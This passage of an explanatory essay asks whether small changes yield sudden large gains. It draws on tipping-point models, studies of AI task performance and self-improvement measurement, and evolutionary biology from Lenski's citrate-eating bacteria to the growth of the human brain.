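The calculation leaves out luck, which matters most at the beginning. By J. B. S. Haldane's approximation, a single organism with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of founding a line that lasts. Otherwise, the line dies out while it is still rare. The calculation also assumes that both variants need the same resources. If the new one can live partly on food that the old one doesn't eat, the two may settle into a stable mixture, and a slightly larger advantage will then change their proportions slightly.

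### Tipping points

A shallow lake can take in fertiliser from nearby farms for years and stay clear, then suddenly turn murky. Water plants help keep the water clear, and clear water lets in the light the plants need. Fertiliser feeds algae, which block that light. Once the fertiliser passes a certain level, the plants die back and the lake can no longer stay clear. Reducing the fertiliser to just below that level will not make the water clear again, because the plants are gone.

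This simple equation has the same structure:

rate of change of x = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, with low values for clear and high values for murky, and a is the pressure on it. The system's resting states are the values at which x stops changing. On a graph with pressure on the horizontal axis and resting states on the vertical axis, they form a stretched S. The lower arm rises gently to the right until the pressure reaches about 0.385, where the curve bends back to the left. At about −0.385 it bends again into an upper arm that rises to the right. The lower and upper arms are stable, but on the middle stretch the slightest disturbance pushes the system away towards one of the arms.

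Suppose the system starts on the lower arm at a pressure of 0, where x is −1. As the pressure slowly rises to 0.38, x rises to −0.63. At 0.39 the lower arm no longer exists, and x jumps to about 1.16. The last 0.01 of pressure moves x nearly five times as far as the first 0.38 did. The system returns to the lower arm only if the pressure falls below −0.385.

This is closer to a true break than the other examples, because the system has no stable states between the two arms, so holding the pressure still cannot stop it halfway. It still passes through the values in between on its way up, sometimes slowly at first. It also recovers more slowly from small nudges before it tips, taking about ten times as long at a pressure of 0.38 as at 0. Similarly, the neutron count in Chicago took longer to settle when the pile was just below the critical point.

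Slow recovery is a useful warning only if the pressure rises slowly enough for people to watch the system recover. It also doesn't show how far the system will move once it tips. Jumps with other causes may happen without this warning. For example, success on a 100-step task can jump as the steps become more reliable, without any recovery slowing down first.

### How averaging smooths many thresholds

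Suppose AI ability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and each of 1,000 tasks is impossible below its own threshold and easy above it. If the thresholds are spread evenly, every extra point of ability lets the AI do 10 more tasks, so the total rises in a straight line even though each task changes abruptly.

If 500 of the tasks instead share a threshold at 50, while the rest are still spread evenly, the total climbs slowly to 250, jumps to 750 and then climbs slowly to 1,000. In general, the slope of the total at any level of ability is the number of thresholds per point at that level. So we can infer little about the total from knowing that individual tasks have thresholds, unless we also know how many of the thresholds coincide. Yudkowsky's view that a few genetic changes opened many domains to humans at once amounts to the claim that many thresholds coincide for minds.

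*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for coinciding thresholds in ordinary work. In the study, 41 language models did written tasks from over 6,000 types of work in an American government database, and people with experience of that work graded the answers. "Crashing waves" would mean that success drops steeply as tasks get longer, so that a better model suddenly masters many tasks of similar length. Instead, success averaged 60% and fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task took a person ten times as long. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to over 70%.

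Success appears to fall more steeply with length on software tasks. Mertens and colleagues reanalysed data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found a decline about four times as steep (in log-odds) as on their own tasks. They suspect this is because METR's tasks have more definite right answers. Their own tasks may also have hidden difficulties with long work, because the models received all the information they needed and had to answer in 700 words or fewer. The study therefore didn't test whether models could keep a project going for a week.

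Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake people on large groups of tasks from one year to the next. Their data support this for the kind of work and the period they studied. They also suggest that individual workers are less likely to be surprised, which is harder to establish from averages. If each task had a sharp threshold and the thresholds were scattered, the average would rise just as gradually, but someone whose job depended on one task could still lose that job suddenly.

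Averaging over many tasks also smooths progress much less when tasks come in bundles. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, the thresholds for doing them are spread evenly and at random, and an AI can take over a job only if it can do all ten. When it can do half of all tasks, it can take over about 0.1% of jobs. When it can do 90% of tasks, it can take over 35% of jobs, and the remaining 65% follow as it becomes able to do the last 10% of tasks. The share of jobs it can take over therefore rises steeply near the end, even though the share of tasks it can do rises steadily. In practice, many employers would split the jobs up and give the AI the parts it could do, which would make its impact more gradual again.

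Even perfect averaging spreads the change over a range of ability, not over time. If ability went from 0 to 100 in a month, all 1,000 tasks would become feasible within that month.

### Steep and flat stages in a chain

The chain rule of calculus gives the steepness of the whole path from a design to its effect on the world:

impact per unit of design = (ability per unit of design) × (performance per unit of ability) × (impact per unit of performance)

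The effect of a small design change is easiest to trace in percentages, because each stage between the design and its impact multiplies the percentage change by some factor. In a 100-step task, a 0.01% improvement in the reliability of each step raises the chance of success by about 1%, so this stage multiplies small changes by 100. If the other stages pass on percentage changes unchanged, the final impact also rises by about 1%. But suppose the task accounts for only 1% of the value of a larger project, and the rest of the project can go ahead without it. That stage multiplies changes by 0.01, so the two stages together multiply them by 100 × 0.01 = 1, and a 0.01% improvement in reliability adds only about 0.01% to the value of the project.

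One steep stage therefore makes the whole path steep unless another stage is flat enough to cancel it. Several moderately steep stages can also combine to make a steep path. Three stages that each multiply a change by 10 together multiply it by 1,000, although someone who studied only one of them might see nothing alarming.

If one stage in a causal chain doesn't respond to changes in its input, changes to the stages before it don't affect the final outcome. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky asks what good it would do to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when design time is no longer what delays vaccines. Faster design has almost no effect on public health if testing and approval still take the same time.

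But the rule holds only for small changes around the present position. A stage that is flat now may be steep further along. Extra range, for example, did not help early aircraft cross the Atlantic until they could almost reach the other side. Multiplying slopes also fails at a true break like the one in the lake, because the slope there is not finite. A later stage can keep such a break out of the final result only if it gives the same result on both sides of the break, or if it averages over many lakes that tip at different times.

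### What to measure

Several of these processes can produce the same graph of results, so telling them apart usually takes evidence about the underlying mechanism. To check for coinciding thresholds, researchers would need to test successive AI systems on the same tasks and record when each task became feasible. Average scores, including most benchmark scores, omit that information. To check for a tipping point, researchers would need to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery.

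It is easier to tell whether something multiplies itself when everything else is held constant. In Chicago, pulling a control rod out of Fermi's nuclear pile raised the neutron count even below the critical point, so a rise alone didn't show that the pile had passed that point. Fermi knew it had because the count kept rising while the rod stayed in place.

He could also predict when k would reach 1. A neutron count that grows faster and faster is hard to extrapolate, but 1 ÷ total equals 1 − k, which falls steadily to zero as k approaches 1. His team plotted a similar quantity against the number of layers in the pile and extended the line to zero to find the critical layer. They knew from theory what to plot, and they had already built thirty smaller piles.

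Nobody has an equally good measure for AI. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR recently spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version. Even if both estimates are right, they do not give a value for k, because AI might double the pace of research once and not raise it further. For k to be above 1, each gain must lead to a larger one without extra staff, chips or money, and no leading company is likely to hold those fixed to test this.

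Long tasks present a similar difficulty. Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results fairly well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and an AI that succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord abandoned this model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after an analysis by Gus Hamilton convinced him that the risk falls as a task goes on. Two curves fitted the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length for 99% reliability differed by a factor of twenty.

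Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data behind such curves can't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look the same. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, at 0.1% per step in the easy half of the tasks and 5% per step in the hard half. Over the first ten steps, the average failure rate appears to be 2.3% per step. Between 100 and 1,000 steps, it appears to be only 0.1%, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

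Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If the risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the two short runs do better, the second hour of a long task must be riskier than the first. In one release of METR's data, Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models, which is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The pattern could also arise if human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. To rule that out, researchers would have to give AI systems the same task at several lengths.

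## Do small genetic changes produce large gains in fitness?

Yudkowsky's main example comes from evolution, where researchers can directly test the effect of a small design change. They can revive bacteria frozen decades ago, add a single mutation and count the offspring, with everything else held fixed.

### From genes to fitness

The *genotype-phenotype map* is the relation between an organism's genes (its genotype) and its body and behaviour (its phenotype). Many genotypes lead to the same phenotype. Cells read a gene in three-letter words, and the 64 possible words stand for only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, plus a stop signal. Many one-letter changes therefore leave the protein unchanged, while others ruin it.

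In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright suggested picturing fitness as height over the space of genotypes, with similar genotypes side by side. Natural selection tends to move a population uphill on this *fitness landscape*, and a small genetic change that greatly increases fitness takes it up a cliff. But the picture has only two horizontal directions. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, each of which can change into three others, so nearly 14 million genotypes are one letter away. A population that appears to be at a peak may therefore still be able to gain fitness through a mutation that the picture leaves out.

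The effect of one mutation often depends on which others the organism carries, which biologists call *epistasis*. If one mutation multiplies fitness by 1.02 and another by 1.03, an organism with both should have 1.02 × 1.03 = 1.0506 times the original fitness, and any other result is epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that without epistasis, a mutation would change fitness by the same factor whenever it arose, so later steps in evolution would not depend on earlier ones.

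Biologists have measured some small fitness landscapes. In 2006, Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. In 2023, Andrei Papkou and colleagues measured over 260,000 versions of another *E. coli* enzyme in the presence of an antibiotic that targets it. These covered nearly every possible combination of DNA letters at nine positions in the enzyme's gene. With most versions, the bacteria barely grew. The landscape had 514 peaks, but many paths led to the highest ones with fitness rising at every step.

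Changing a few letters in a gene can make an enormous difference to fitness, and the order of the changes matters. However, both landscapes cover a tiny part of one gene, and much of their steepness depends on the antibiotic, because resistance gives no benefit without it.

### Why small mutations are likelier to help

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope nearly in focus. A tiny turn of a knob has about an even chance of improving the image, while a large random turn almost certainly makes it worse.

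His geometric model describes an organism by n traits, which make it a point in n-dimensional space. The best possible organism for the environment is another point, at a distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point. With a single trait, half of all mutations help as long as they are not so large that they overshoot. With many traits, most directions lead mainly sideways, and a long step sideways ends further away than it began. For large n:

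chance of helping ≈ 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n ÷ 2z

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table gives the results for 100 traits:

| Size of mutation (share of the distance to the best point) | Chance that it helps | Rate of spreading (best size = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46% | 27 |
| 10% | 31% | 91 |
| 15% | 23% | 100 |
| 20% | 16% | 93 |
| 40% | 2.3% | 27 |
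| 60% | 0.13% | 2 |

Fisher took the middle column as a reason to think that evolution works through very small changes. The last column applies a correction by the population geneticist Motoo Kimura. A helpful mutation's chance of surviving while it is still rare is roughly proportional to its advantage, so the smallest mutations are the most likely to help but also the most likely to vanish. If advantage grows in proportion to size, medium-sized mutations are the most likely to spread, and a mutation that covers 40% of the distance spreads as often as one that covers 2%. Discover's *The genetics of adaptation, mutations of large effect?* describes how Allen Orr and Jerry Coyne used Kimura's point in 1992 to argue that biologists had relied too heavily on Fisher's argument.

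The last column also assumes that mutations of every size arise equally often. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher did not address how often each size arises. We therefore can't determine from his geometry alone how common large gains are.

Orr studied the whole climb instead of a single step. A population far from the best point can benefit from a large mutation, but each success brings it closer, until a step of the same size would overshoot. A typical climb therefore has a few large steps, mostly early, and many small ones. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, each gain was smaller than the one before, though the researchers could observe only three steps. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* compared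 six strains of bacteria that differed in how well their protein-making machinery worked. Three strains acquired 5, 10 and 12 mutations in that machinery, with more in the less fit strains, and the other three acquired none.

*Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* describes another of Orr's results, that if an organism is already fitter than nearly all its possible mutants, the fitness gains from helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution under fairly general conditions. About 0.7% of helpful mutations then give more than five times the average gain. These make up about 4% of the mutations that spread, because mutations with larger gains are more likely to survive. A gain of a hundred times the average would essentially never happen.

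That is a strong prediction against giant leaps, but it assumes the organism is already well adapted. It also concerns fitness, and a mutation that raises fitness by only 1% may still do something quite new. Orr notes in *The Genetic Theory of Adaptation* that changes in body form have sometimes involved only a modest number of genetic changes, a few of them with large effects.

### How drifting molecules reach a new shape

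Fisher's model treats mutations as direct changes to traits, which leaves out the genotype-phenotype map. Models of RNA folding include it. RNA is a chain molecule with four letters, like DNA, and it folds where its letters pair with one another. Its sequence is the genotype, its folded shape is the phenotype, and a computer can estimate the shape from the sequence.

In 1998 the theorists Walter Fontana and Peter Schuster simulated about 1,000 RNA molecules, each 76 letters long, which copied themselves with occasional errors. The closer a molecule's shape was to a particular cloverleaf, the faster it multiplied. The molecules all started with the same sequence, and after about 11 million replications the cloverleaf had taken over. After a short initial phase, the population repeatedly got no closer to the cloverleaf for a long period and then suddenly moved much closer.

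The molecules kept changing during the flat periods. Fontana and Schuster took 2,199 sequences that fold into the cloverleaf and tried all 228 one-letter changes to each. The shape stayed the same in 28% of cases, so a typical sequence had about 64 neighbours with the same shape, and those had same-shape neighbours of their own. A population can drift a long way through such sequences with no change in fitness. As it drifts, different new shapes come within one mutation of it, until one of them happens to be fitter.

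They also defined a change of shape as *discontinuous* if the new shape is not *near* the old one. Nearness depends on mutation rather than resemblance. One shape is near another if a single mutation is very likely to produce it, averaged over the many sequences that fold into the other shape. One-letter changes to the cloverleaf sequences produced more than 140,000 different shapes, but only about 20 appeared often enough to count as near the cloverleaf. One shape can be near another without the reverse being true, because changing a single letter can easily break a long paired stretch but can rarely create one.

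In this sense, "discontinuous" describes how improbable a transition is, whatever its effect on fitness. In the run that Fontana and Schuster analysed most closely, sudden gains in fitness mostly coincided with discontinuous transitions. But two early gains came from quick series of continuous transitions, and one discontinuous transition had no effect on fitness. Every transition on the path to the cloverleaf, continuous or not, resulted from changing a single letter.

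A discontinuous transition can happen only if the rest of the sequence is already suitable, which is rare, so long periods of drift came first. The preparatory mutations brought no benefit when they occurred, so someone tracking only fitness would have seen no change. A companion paper, *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, reports preliminary runs with different population sizes in which the number of discontinuous transitions stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the transitions depend more on how RNA folds than on chance events in a single run. However, the simulations gave the molecules a fixed target, which natural evolution lacks.

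### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-documented case in living organisms comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, grown in flasks with a little glucose as food. Each day his laboratory moves 1% of every population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later thaw and grow together with the ancestor. The ratio of the two growth rates is the evolved population's relative fitness.

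Fitness rose in the same way nearly everywhere. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give a formula that fits the average over the first 50,000 generations:

relative fitness = (0.00515 × generations + 1)^0.095

Fitness comes to 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. More than a third of the gain therefore came in the first 2,000 generations. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, Lenski (2017) writes that fitness at first rose in visible steps, because the early helpful mutations had large effects.

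The formula has no upper limit, and it fits the first 50,000 generations much better than a rival formula that levels off. Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further competitions to test whether its predictions still held. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness in nine of the populations rose by 5.1%. The formula without a limit had predicted 3.9%, and the one with a limit had predicted 1.3%.

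One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical related to citric acid that keeps iron dissolved. The flasks have always contained about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, because it uses its gene for the protein that brings citrate into the cell only without oxygen. By generation 31,500, a cell in this population had accidentally copied a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that included the gene. The extra copy landed next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present, which allowed the cell's descendants to eat citrate.

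The new arrangement barely let the bacteria grow on citrate. In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) put one copy of it into a closely related strain that couldn't use citrate. After the glucose ran out, these bacteria took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, and then grew poorly. In the evolution experiment, they would have moved to a new flask within 24 hours. Their advantage over the same strain without the change was 1%. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) measured a 2.2% advantage from the original mutation in the earliest known citrate-eater.

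The large effect came about 1,500 generations later, or seven and a half months. Shortly after generation 33,000, descendants with further mutations could use the citrate well, and the population grew several-fold. In 2012 Blount and colleagues attributed this to extra copies of the new arrangement, because a strain they gave many copies grew about as well as bacteria from generation 33,000. Leon and colleagues put more weight on a mutation in another gene. That gene lets the cell recover succinate, a nutrient it pushes out in exchange for citrate.

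The bacteria gained access to a new food source almost at once. Their competitive fitness rose by 1 or 2%, and their population size jumped only after further improvements. The size of that jump depended as much on the citrate in the flask as on the bacteria, and without citrate the same mutation would not have helped them. The unused citrate was an *overhang*, a stock of unused ability or resources that can suddenly become usable when one missing piece is added.

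Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, report that bacteria that could not eat citrate survived beside the citrate-eaters for some 10,000 generations. When the researchers raised early citrate-eaters on citrate alone for 2,500 generations, the bacteria grew faster, but many cells died, and some of the evolved strains were less fit than their ancestors. The new ability seems to have been poorly matched to the rest of the cell.

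### What prepared the way

None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to use citrate by generation 70,000. The mutation may be very rare, or it may need earlier mutations to be useful or even possible. To find out, the researchers thawed bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Of 270 samples, 13 produced citrate-eaters, and all 13 came from generation 20,000 or later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, also searched 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and found no citrate-eaters.

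To see what the population's earlier history had changed, Blount and colleagues gave four strains many copies of the citrate arrangement at once. A strain from the branch that later produced the citrate-eaters grew well on citrate, while the ancestor and strains from two other branches grew slowly and unreliably. This is direct evidence of epistasis. One of the helpful earlier mutations probably improved the use of acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose, and also happened to help growth on citrate.

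Blount and colleagues divide the evolution of a new trait into three stages: mutations that make the trait possible, a mutation that produces it, and mutations that make it effective. They think new functions probably typically evolve this way, though they could study only one case in such detail.

The results are less consistent for a single copy, which is what the first citrate-eater had. Leon and colleagues found that the mutation would probably have raised even the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, although that is close to the smallest difference they could detect. It reduced fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, and in five of those by more than 20%. So the population did not move steadily towards the point where eating citrate would be an advantage, and some of its branches moved away from it.

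They explain the long wait mainly by competition. Early on, other mutations raised fitness by far more than 1%. If one lineage gains 1% from citrate and another gains 10% from using glucose better, after 100 generations the second has grown about 5,000 times as much as the first, and the citrate-eaters are probably gone before they can improve. A weak new ability could last long enough to become a strong one only after the easy gains on glucose had run out.

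Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, doubt that citrate-eating mutants are rare. They obtained 46 separate mutants. Some appeared within 12 generations, and the improved forms appeared within 100. Six came from Lenski's own ancestral strain after about nine weeks, one in a medium equivalent to his and five in a medium with glycerol instead of glucose. They conclude that the long wait resulted from Lenski's procedure.

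The two results fit together better than the dispute suggests. Van Hofwegen's group moved the bacteria to new flasks once a week instead of once a day. A cell that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gets nothing from it in a one-day cycle, but in a weekly cycle it has more than four days to multiply while other cells starve. The same kind of mutations that raised fitness by a percent or two under the daily schedule could determine which cells grew at all under the weekly one. How much preparation a gain needs therefore depends on the environment as well as on the genes.

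### Extra toes and gradual eyes

A body part can appear suddenly when a small genetic change adds to many earlier ones. Guinea pigs normally have three toes on each hind foot, but some are born with a fourth. In the 1930s Wright crossed a three-toed strain with a four-toed one. Nearly all the offspring had three toes, and about a quarter of the next generation had four. A single gene could produce this pattern, but further crosses ruled that out. Wright concluded that several genes and other influences, such as the mother's age, add up to a continuous quantity, and that the fourth toe develops only when this quantity passes a threshold.

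Suppose the hidden quantity follows a normal distribution and the threshold lies two standard deviations above the average. Then 2.3% of the animals have the extra toe. If breeding raises the average by one standard deviation, the share rises to 16%, and a second increase of the same size takes it to 50%. An animal that would otherwise fall just below the threshold can gain a whole extra toe from one small mutation, though the share of four-toed animals in the population still changes gradually.

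The extra toe is a large change in form, but there is no reason to think it brings a large gain in fitness. It also did not have to evolve from scratch. Guinea pigs' distant ancestors had the toe, and guinea pigs still have the genes that build the other toes on the foot. The last mutation only tips a developmental process that can already make toes into making one more.

An eye looks like a much harder thing to make by degrees. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. They worked out a series of 1% changes that bends the patch into a cup, narrows the opening and forms a lens. At every stage the eye resolves more detail than before. The whole series takes 1,829 steps, and 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,829 times is about 80 million. They assumed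 selection so weak that a feature changes by only 0.005% per generation, which gives

ln(80 million) ÷ ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000 generations

For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is less than 400,000 years.

The calculation shows that a path without cliffs leads from a light-sensitive patch to a camera-like eye, but not that evolution took this path. Nilsson and Pelger chose the steps and assumed that suitable genetic variation was always available. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reran the model with similar results, but notes that it covers only the geometry of the eye, not the nerve circuits needed to use an image. Nilsson told The New York Times (2026) that the estimate was "not precise in any way at all".

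Some improvements in vision can also help an animal survive more than others. If a fish has to see a predator at two metres to escape, extending its sight from 1.9 to 2.1 metres may matter more than many earlier improvements.

### Sudden in the fossil record

A change that takes 400,000 years can look instantaneous in the fossil record. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species change little for millions of years, and that most change in form happens in comparatively short periods when new species split off. They called this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*.

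Punctuated equilibrium is a claim about when evolutionary change happens, though people often take it to mean that evolution proceeds by large mutations. The bursts of change it describes are short only on a geological scale, often lasting tens of thousands of years. An animal whose body length grows by 0.01% per generation doubles in length in about 7,000 generations. Nobody watching would notice the change, but if the animal breeds yearly and the rock layers are 10,000 years apart, the fossils may go from small to large with nothing in between.

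A large gain in fitness can also leave no visible trace in fossils. The citrate mutation appeared in a single cell, but a fossil of that cell would have looked like its neighbours. Evidence for or against punctuated equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether small genetic changes bring large gains in fitness. Finding out how large individual steps were requires genetic data and breeding experiments, or at least a fossil record fine enough to separate the generations.

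### How common are large gains?

Large losses from small changes are common, since changing a single DNA letter can disable a vital gene. Large gains are harder to find, partly because populations have usually acquired the easy ones already. Lenski notes that each of his populations has tested billions of mutations. Only about 14 million one-letter changes are possible, so each population has probably tried nearly all of them many times. A population would hardly have needed decades to find a one-letter change that brought a large and lasting gain. Any large gains that remain must depend on several changes together, a rare rearrangement of the DNA, or new conditions.

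In a new environment, a single mutation can greatly increase fitness even if selection never favored it before. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück studied *E. coli* that survived a virus lethal to the rest of the population. They showed that the resistant cells had acquired their mutations before they met the virus. These mutations had given the cells no advantage until the virus arrived, when a single one was enough for a cell to survive.

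In a population that has lived in the same conditions for thousands of generations, most gains are small, and the rare large ones tend to depend on earlier mutations. The citrate case is one example, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion*, a study of bacteria kept for long periods without fresh food, also found that helpful mutations frequently depended on earlier ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for how common this dependence is across living things, because the measured fitness landscapes cover short stretches of single genes and the long experiments involve microbes in flasks.

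## How large was the step from apes to humans, and what caused it?

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* that humans and chimpanzees last had a common ancestor between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is about 240,000 generations in each lineage. The ancestor was neither a human nor a chimpanzee, but its brain was probably about as large as a chimpanzee's, so people who discuss the step to humans usually take chimpanzees as the starting point.

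### A brain about three times as large

*Australopithecus*, an upright-walking relative of humans that lived in Africa around three million years ago, had a brain of about 450 cm³, similar to a great ape's. Modern humans and Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500 cm³, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

The growth in between was slow and uneven. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies. Brain volume hardly changed between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, paused until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. It has shrunk slightly since. Over the whole period it grew by an average of 0.001% per generation, and the first phase of growth lasted about 20,000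 generations.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, doubt that there were long pauses. They studied 285 skulls species by species and took body size into account. Brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species, with no sign of a leap when a new species appeared. Their results differ from Gingerich's partly because he treated the fossils as one broad lineage and looked at volume alone. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* criticises the habit of reading human evolution as the steady change of a single lineage. Even so, neither Gingerich's dataset nor the 2024 one contains a sudden jump in brain size.

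The usual neuron counts are 86 billion for humans and 28 billion for chimpanzees, but both are uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human figure is an average from four men's brains. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. He thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist whose group produced the figure of 86 billion, explains in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that she predicted the chimpanzee figure from the size of the chimpanzee brain rather than counting neurons. Humans could have anywhere from about two to three and a half times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

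*Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* reports 3.7 billion neurons in one half of a chimpanzee's neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, or about 7.4 billion in both halves. The human cortex has about 16 billion, a little over twice as many. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* gives 6.4 billion neurons for the whole brain of a macaque monkey. By whole-brain counts, a chimpanzee has more than four times as many neurons as a macaque, while a human has only about three times as many as a chimpanzee.

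### How few genetic changes could do this?

Neurons come from dividing cells in the embryo. If all these cells divided once more before turning into neurons, the brain would have twice as many neurons. A threefold increase therefore needs fewer than two extra divisions per cell. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which lengthened growth before birth, may account for much of the difference. The layers and mix of cell types in the cortex stayed much the same, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, so evolution seems to have added more of what apes already had.

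Biologists know some of the genes involved. Yoo and colleagues list three that only humans have and that other studies link to the evolution of the frontal cortex: *SRGAP2C*, *NOTCH2NL* and a member of the *ARHGAP11* family. All three arose when a stretch of DNA was accidentally copied, as did the citrate mutation in Lenski's bacteria. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the *ARHGAP11* gene into marmoset monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and more folded cortex. The gene's effect depends on a single DNA letter that changed after the gene was copied. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes another cause, extra copies of a short protein segment. Nobody knows how many changes the human brain needed, or how much each contributed.

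The percentage of shared DNA is little help, partly because it depends on how people count. The first chimpanzee genome paper, in 2005, found that 1.23% of the letters differed. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for lining up genomes, reports 1.93% using newer and more complete data. The familiar figure of 5% also counts letters that one species has gained or lost. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome could not be matched one-to-one with another's, though much of this is repetitive DNA that is hard to line up.

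A difference of 1.93% is about 54 million letters of DNA, most of which probably have little or no effect on the animal. Genetic distance is also a poor predictor of outcomes. The ancestors of gorillas split from those of humans and chimpanzees between 10.6 and 10.9 million years ago, so chimpanzees are on the whole genetically closer to humans than to gorillas. Yet chimpanzees and gorillas are both forest apes with small populations. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this supports his argument, since chimpanzees are genetically closer to humans but differ from them far more in outcome.

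### Most of the growth came late

The table compares brain volume with population and technology. The early population figures are rough, and the brain volumes are typical values for the lineage that led to modern humans.

| Years ago | Brain volume | People alive | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 450 cm³ | unknown | simple stone tools |
| 1.5 million | 900 cm³ | unknown | handaxes |
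| 100,000 | 1,400 cm³ | probably under a million | spears with stone tips, fire |
| 12,000 | 1,400 cm³ | about 5 million | bows, sewn clothes, first steps towards farming |
| 2,000 | 1,350 cm³ | 200 to 300 million | iron, writing, watermills |
| 0 | 1,350 cm³ | over 8 billion | reactors, computers, spacecraft |

Energy use rises with population and technology. A human body uses about 100 watts from food. If we allow another 150 watts for firewood, 5 million people used a little over a gigawatt, about as much as one large power station delivers today. People now use around 19,000 gigawatts, or about 2,300 watts each.

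Any quantity that grows by a steady percentage makes most of its absolute gain near the end, so counting doublings is fairer. Yoo and colleagues estimate from genetic data that the common ancestor had a breeding population of about 198,000, which is close to the number of chimpanzees alive now, though it isn't a head count. The population then doubled between four and five times over nearly six million years to reach 5 million people, and almost eleven more times to reach 8 billion. So about 70% of the doublings happened in the last 0.2% of the time, when brains were not growing.

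The human lineage spread geographically before its population grew much. *Homo erectus* had left Africa by 1.8 million years ago, with a brain about half the size of ours. Modern humans reached Australia at least 50,000 years ago and the Americas at least 15,000 years ago, and most of the large animals in both places later died out. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed.

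The late growth probably didn't have a genetic cause that skulls don't reveal. Brains can change inside without growing, and human evolution didn't stop 12,000 years ago, but people in the Americas had almost no contact with Asia after the ice age and invented farming, cities and writing on their own. Unless the necessary genetic changes happened separately on both sides of the Pacific, they were in place before the two populations parted. The end of the ice age is more likely to have set off farming, since the climate became warmer and steadier in many places at about the same time. The capacity for civilisation would then have been an overhang, unused for at least several thousand years and probably much longer.

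### Fitness, intelligence and dominance

People who say humans "jumped" may mean that humans left more offspring, that each person became cleverer, or that the species came to control more of the world.

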